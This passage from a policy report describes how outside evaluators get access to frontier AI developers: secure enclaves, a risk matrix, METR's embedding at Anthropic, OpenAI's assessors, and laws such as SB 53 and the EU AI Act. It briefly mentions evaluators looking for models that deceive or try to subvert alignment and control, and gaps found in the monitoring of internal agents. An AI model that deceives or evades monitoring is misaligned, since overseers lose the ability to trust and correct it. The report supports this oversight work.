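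A secure enclave is more useful when neither side wants to show its material to the other. The company supplies its model, the evaluator supplies its test questions, and an isolated machine runs the test and releases only the results both agreed to share. The company cannot see the questions and train its next model to answer them, and the evaluator cannot copy the weights. According to Charnock and colleagues, current systems require everyone to be online at the same time, and the tools need to be more efficient for large calculations. An enclave also suits a test planned in advance better than an investigation in which each question depends on the previous answer.

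*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) offers a way to choose among such arrangements. The report, written for RUSI, a British defence research institute, uses a matrix to rate seven security risks for each of six types of access, from sending queries to using the company's computing infrastructure. The risks include theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after an evaluation has ended. A company can look up the access an evaluator needs, find the most serious risks and choose controls for them. For example, it might use an account that expires automatically so that an evaluator can't keep access after finishing the work.

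The matrix makes it harder for a company to refuse all access on vague security grounds, because the company has to identify the risk it is worried about. But the ratings are only indicative, since they come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not from records of how often such accidents happen. Google supported the project. The study covers outside companies and researchers but not government regulators, whose legal powers could raise different problems.

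### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reported that six METR researchers had company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

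OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months looking in training, evaluations and internal deployment for signs that models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

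| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they see | Internal tools, and information on models, safety practices and risk management | Models, tools and records within a separate scope agreed with each assessor |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Varies; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who lack prior approval |
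| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, and METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay; Apollo can describe the limits on its work |

Anthropic's arrangement is broader, but METR's first results show how much a redaction can matter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic's research that METR published on November 5. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably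 improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, although it would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question instead of Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, because METR took no payment for the work and could disclose that the redactions were extensive. METR had also seen private evidence in earlier reviews. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says it read five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February risk report and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

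Some critics doubt that this amounts to independent oversight. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Both arrangements provide desks and laptops, but a bank examiner works for a regulator, and a bank cannot end the examination because it dislikes the findings.

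Critics say OpenAI's programme falls well short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed really able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Interviews matter because staff can point out problems that an assessor would not think to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

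Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. Narrow access can still produce useful findings. In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

Access that depends on a company's consent can also end without warning. The *Financial Times* reported in September that Anthropic had not given the UK AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to Muncaster. The institute had evaluated 30 models between 2023 and 2025, but those evaluations did not entitle it to test the next one.

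### Duties to report and rights to inspect

Most current rules for frontier AI rely on a duty to report, which requires a company to pass on certain facts it knows. A right to inspect would let outsiders look for facts the company has missed or would prefer to keep private.

| Rule | What developers must report | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A public safety framework, information on new models, critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | No routine access to models or logs |
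| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | A safety framework and serious safety incidents | No routine access to models or logs |
| The EU's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice | Risk assessments and serious incidents | The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models; the code also calls for outside evaluation |
| The US framework of June 2026 | Nothing compulsory | Government access before release, if the developer agrees |

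SB 53 is unusual in covering internal deployment. The largest developers must regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. But the office receives only the developer's summary, not the logs behind it. The public sees even less, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests.

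SB 53's definition of an incident mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and certain kinds of deception by a model. The Medicare breach apparently hurt nobody, so it probably would not have qualified. If it had, OpenAI would have been required to tell California by about August 27, two weeks before it told Australia. Under the RAISE Act's 72-hour limit, the deadline would have been about August 15. Neither deadline would have started in June, because OpenAI had not yet discovered the breach. A shorter deadline therefore does not reduce the time a company takes to notice what its models have done.

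The EU goes further by giving the European Commission a right to inspect general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require information from a model's developer. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. This right is better suited to a model on the European market than to one that a company uses only internally, since the Act exempts some purely internal uses.

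Under the code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues note that the code does not specify what this means in practice, and they suggest three levels. Black-box access with little information might be enough for a minor update. A large jump in ability would justify some access to internals and substantial information, and a step change in ability would justify full access. These levels are only proposals, so a company could sign the code and still argue for less access.

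The American framework is a weaker legal safeguard but could provide access sooner. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the arrangement, so outsiders could not tell which models officials had tested, how thoroughly they had tested them or what they did with the results. The government could still act forcefully without an inspection system. In June, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

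Companies have made some promises beyond these rules. Anthropic says that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms. This body could withdraw accreditation, which would discourage auditors from pleasing the companies they examine. They also recommend disclosing financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies.

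Inspectors also need developers to keep records. When a setting turned off the logging of flagged conversations at Anthropic, an inspector with a legal right to read the safety log would have learned nothing about those conversations. A useful law would therefore require developers to keep records of internal agents and privileged users for a fixed period, and let an inspector choose what to search for. The inspector could run the search on the developer's machines, and the developer could remove customers' data from the results. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 and could include such a rule, but it would need other governments' cooperation to enforce the rule on logs that American companies keep abroad.
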